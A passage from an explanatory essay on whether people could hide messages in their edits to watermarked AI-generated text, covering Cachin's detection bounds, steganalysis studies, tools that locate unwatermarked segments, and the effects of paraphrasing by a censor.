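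D(C‖S) = Σ P_C(x) × log₂(P_C(x)/P_S(x))

The sum runs over all possible texts x. P_C(x) is the probability of x among ordinary texts, and P_S(x) is its probability among texts with a message. If the two distributions are identical, D is zero and the searcher can't learn anything from the text about whether it contains a message. Cachin calls this perfect security. It resembles the undetectable watermarks described earlier, except that it holds even against a searcher with unlimited computing power.

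When D is above zero, it limits how accurate any test can be. Let α be the probability of flagging an ordinary text and β the probability of missing a message. Then

α log₂(α/(1−β)) + (1−α) log₂((1−α)/β) ≤ D

If a searcher must never accuse an innocent writer, then α = 0 and the limit becomes β ≥ 2^(−D). When D = 1, the searcher misses at least half of the messages.

For example, suppose that people choose "big" over "large" 70% of the time, and that a passage contains 40 independent choices of this kind. A sender who uses the two options equally often gives D = 0.119 per choice, or 4.7 for the passage. A simple test would flag any passage in which the more popular option appears 20 times or fewer. It would wrongly flag 0.6% of ordinary passages and catch 56% of those with a message. Cachin's limit is only an upper bound, and at that false positive rate it would allow a detection rate of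 up to 96%.

The searcher can detect messages more reliably with more text. Over ten such passages, the popular option should appear about 280 times in ordinary writing and 200 times in writing with messages, a difference that chance alone would almost never produce. Cachin shows that the rate of missed messages falls exponentially as the sender repeats the same method, provided D is above zero.

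A careful sender could avoid the problem by keeping to the usual 70:30 proportion. In this simple model, D would then be zero, but 40 choices could carry at most 35 bits instead of 40. The limit falls quickly when one option is much more natural than the other, and at 90:10 it is 19 bits.

Cachin assumes that the searcher knows the hiding method and the exact distribution of ordinary text, and lacks only the secret key. Nobody has that distribution for real writing, because it depends on the writer, the subject and the occasion. A person who prefers "large" would fail the 70:30 test in every letter. Cachin warns that the crucial issue is how accurately the model describes real data. The formal definition treats a string of random bits as perfectly hidden among other random bits, but no warden would let prisoners exchange them.

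Edited AI text differs from the model's raw output whether or not it contains a message. The ordinary text used for comparison in Cachin's formula should therefore be AI text that people have edited for innocent reasons, and a searcher would need many examples of it from similar writers.

### How far the threat has been demonstrated

Researchers have built and tested many systems for hiding messages in text, and have shown that some are easy to detect. *Attacks on Lexical Natural Language Steganography Systems* (Taskiran, Topkara and colleagues, 2006) was the first published study of how to detect messages hidden by word substitution. *Steganalysis of synonym-substitution based natural language watermarking* (2009) described a detector that scores how well each word suits its context and gives more weight to rare words. The detector classified 90.0% of texts correctly.

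That accuracy would be far too low for screening ordinary mail. If one letter in a thousand carried a message and the detector were right 90% of the time on both kinds of letter, fewer than one in a hundred flagged letters would contain a message. The result also concerns software that swapped words automatically, and such swaps often leave phrases that sound slightly wrong. A human editor can reject those phrases, so the detector would probably do worse on careful edits by hand.

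Yan and colleagues count 148 methods of hiding messages in text and 60 methods of detecting them, but only five of the detection methods are suited to large language models. They list unrealistic security tests and a lack of ready-to-use software among the field's open problems. The security proofs in their survey cover methods in which a model generates the text. They say methods that modify an existing text can carry little information and risk statistical detection. There is therefore no general proof that a message in human edits would stay hidden, and there is little evidence that a searcher would find it.

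The arithmetic above shows that a short message and a detectable watermark can coexist, but there seems to be no published case of someone sending a message through edits to watermarked AI text. The watermark might make the text look routine, but it would still be little help to the sender, because an unmarked email can carry the same 40 bits.

Most people have no need to hide messages in their edits. Anderson and Petitcolas point out that steganography makes sense only where there is an opponent. Someone who only wants privacy can use an encrypted messaging app. Hiding the existence of a message matters when contact itself is dangerous, such as a soldier's contact with a hostile government, or when a repressive state blocks encrypted traffic. A teacher marking essays can reasonably ignore the possibility. A company worried about leaks or a prison that reads inmates' mail has more reason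 to consider it.

### Looking for edits as gaps in the watermark

Each edit damages the watermark nearby, so a checker with the key could try to find the edits by looking for places where the watermark is missing. Several teams have built tools that divide a document into watermarked and unwatermarked passages, though they built them to find AI text in mixed documents, not hidden messages.

*Efficiently Identifying Watermarked Segments in Mixed-Source Texts* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents two methods. The first cuts the document into blocks of 32 tokens, then 64, 128 and so on, and tests each block separately. On one model and dataset, it detected a red-green watermark in 91% of documents where a tenth of the text was watermarked. Testing each document as a whole detected 60% at the same false positive rate of 3.4%. The second method estimates where the watermarked segment begins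 and ends by averaging each token's score with those of its neighbours, using several window sizes at once.

To measure how accurately a method located the stretch, Zhao and colleagues divided the number of tokens shared by the true and reported stretches by the number in at least one of them. A perfect match scores 1, and a 300-token stretch reported 60 tokens too late scores 0.67. The second method scored between 0.57 and 0.72 for the red-green scheme. In a separate comparison, an exhaustive search scored 0.98 but took about an hour per text, compared with two seconds for the second method. Even the exhaustive search looks only for the ends of a long stretch, not for single changed words inside it.

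Li, Li and Zhang, in *Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models*, tested a different design at the NeurIPS conference in 2024:

1. The software slides a window of 20 tokens along the text and calculates a p-value at each position. Where the mark is intact, the p-values should be close to 0. Where it is missing, they should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. It looks for points where the distribution of p-values changes, considering only intervals of at least 50 tokens.
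3. It compares each candidate with reshuffled blocks of the same p-values and keeps those that chance would rarely produce.

The test texts were 500 tokens long and contained unmarked runs of 100 to 250 tokens that had been inserted or had replaced marked ones. The method usually located the boundaries well for Aaronson's scheme and less well for another scheme. It also reported some false boundaries in fully marked texts, because the watermark was too weak to detect in places.

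Li, Liu and Li (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models*, improved the method by giving more weight to tokens to which the model gave a low probability. In the basic version, a token with a probability of 10% counts 81 times as much as one with a probability of 90%. The software estimates these probabilities from the preceding text, so it doesn't need the original prompt. The new method located boundaries more accurately than the earlier one, but the windows were still 20 tokens long and the replaced runs were still 100 tokens long.

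Forty word changes scattered through the passage are much harder to detect. In the 400-token passage, a 20-token window contains 13 green tokens on average before the edits. About two of the changed words would fall in each window and lower that average to 12.4, but chance alone typically moves the count by about two in either direction. A single window therefore would not distinguish the edited passage from the original. When Zhao and colleagues randomly swapped words at a rate of 20%, the changes weakened the watermark throughout the text without leaving a clear gap, and their location score for the red-green scheme fell to 0.095.

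A locator could do better with a message that filled a whole rewritten paragraph, because it could find the gap in the watermark. But a paragraph that a student rewrote for clarity would leave the same gap, as would a quotation from a book or a run of dates and names that left the model no choice of words. A missing watermark shows at most that something other than the watermarking scheme determined the wording, not what the editor intended.

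The model's original output would be much more useful than the watermark key, because comparing it word by word with the edited text would show every change, with or without a watermark. The searcher would have a list of 40 synonyms, but ordinary polishing also produces such lists. Showing that this one contained a message would still require evidence about the editor's habits or the convention.

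### Rewording a text before passing it on

A warden who can't find a message can try to destroy it. Anderson and Petitcolas describe a censor who changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", which drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?" The exact word apparently mattered, so the change disrupted the message and also alerted the recipient to the interference.

A modern warden could have a language model reword every text before passing it on. This works against a message hidden in word choice because the model picks words without using the sender's convention. If the rewording made a new random choice at all 40 places, no information would remain. Lighter rewording might be enough against a simple message. If each place had a one-in-five chance of a new random choice, about four of the 40 bits would be wrong on average, and the chance that all 40 survived would be 1.5%.

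The sender could prepare for this by hiding a shorter message with enough redundancy for the recipient to correct the errors. At that error rate, the information-theoretic limit is about 21 bits for 40 choices. Yan and colleagues list methods meant to survive rewording, including one designed against paraphrasing. A message can also be carried by what a letter mentions rather than how it is worded, and a faithful paraphrase would preserve it.

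The watermark is less likely to survive because the warden doesn't know which 40 words matter and has to change many others as well. Replacing 100 isolated words, including those 40, would reset 200 scores and reduce the expected z to 3.0, below the threshold. Complete paraphrasing does more damage. Zhao and colleagues' detector found the red-green mark in more than 90% of the marked segments in their documents before GPT-3.5 rewrote those segments, and in only 5% to 17% afterward, depending on the threshold. If the rewording model adds its own watermark, the result will carry that one instead, even where a person wrote the original.

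Paraphrasing a text to remove hidden messages can also damage what the author wrote. A paraphrase may keep the facts of a business memo well enough, but it can change the meaning of a contract or a witness statement, and most of a poem's value is in its wording. An institution that reworded everything it received would risk this damage to every writer's work to block messages that very few of them send. It makes more sense to reword only where there is a specific reason for suspicion. The institution should also run any watermark test before paraphrasing and keep the original, because it can't recover the mark or the author's words from the paraphrase.
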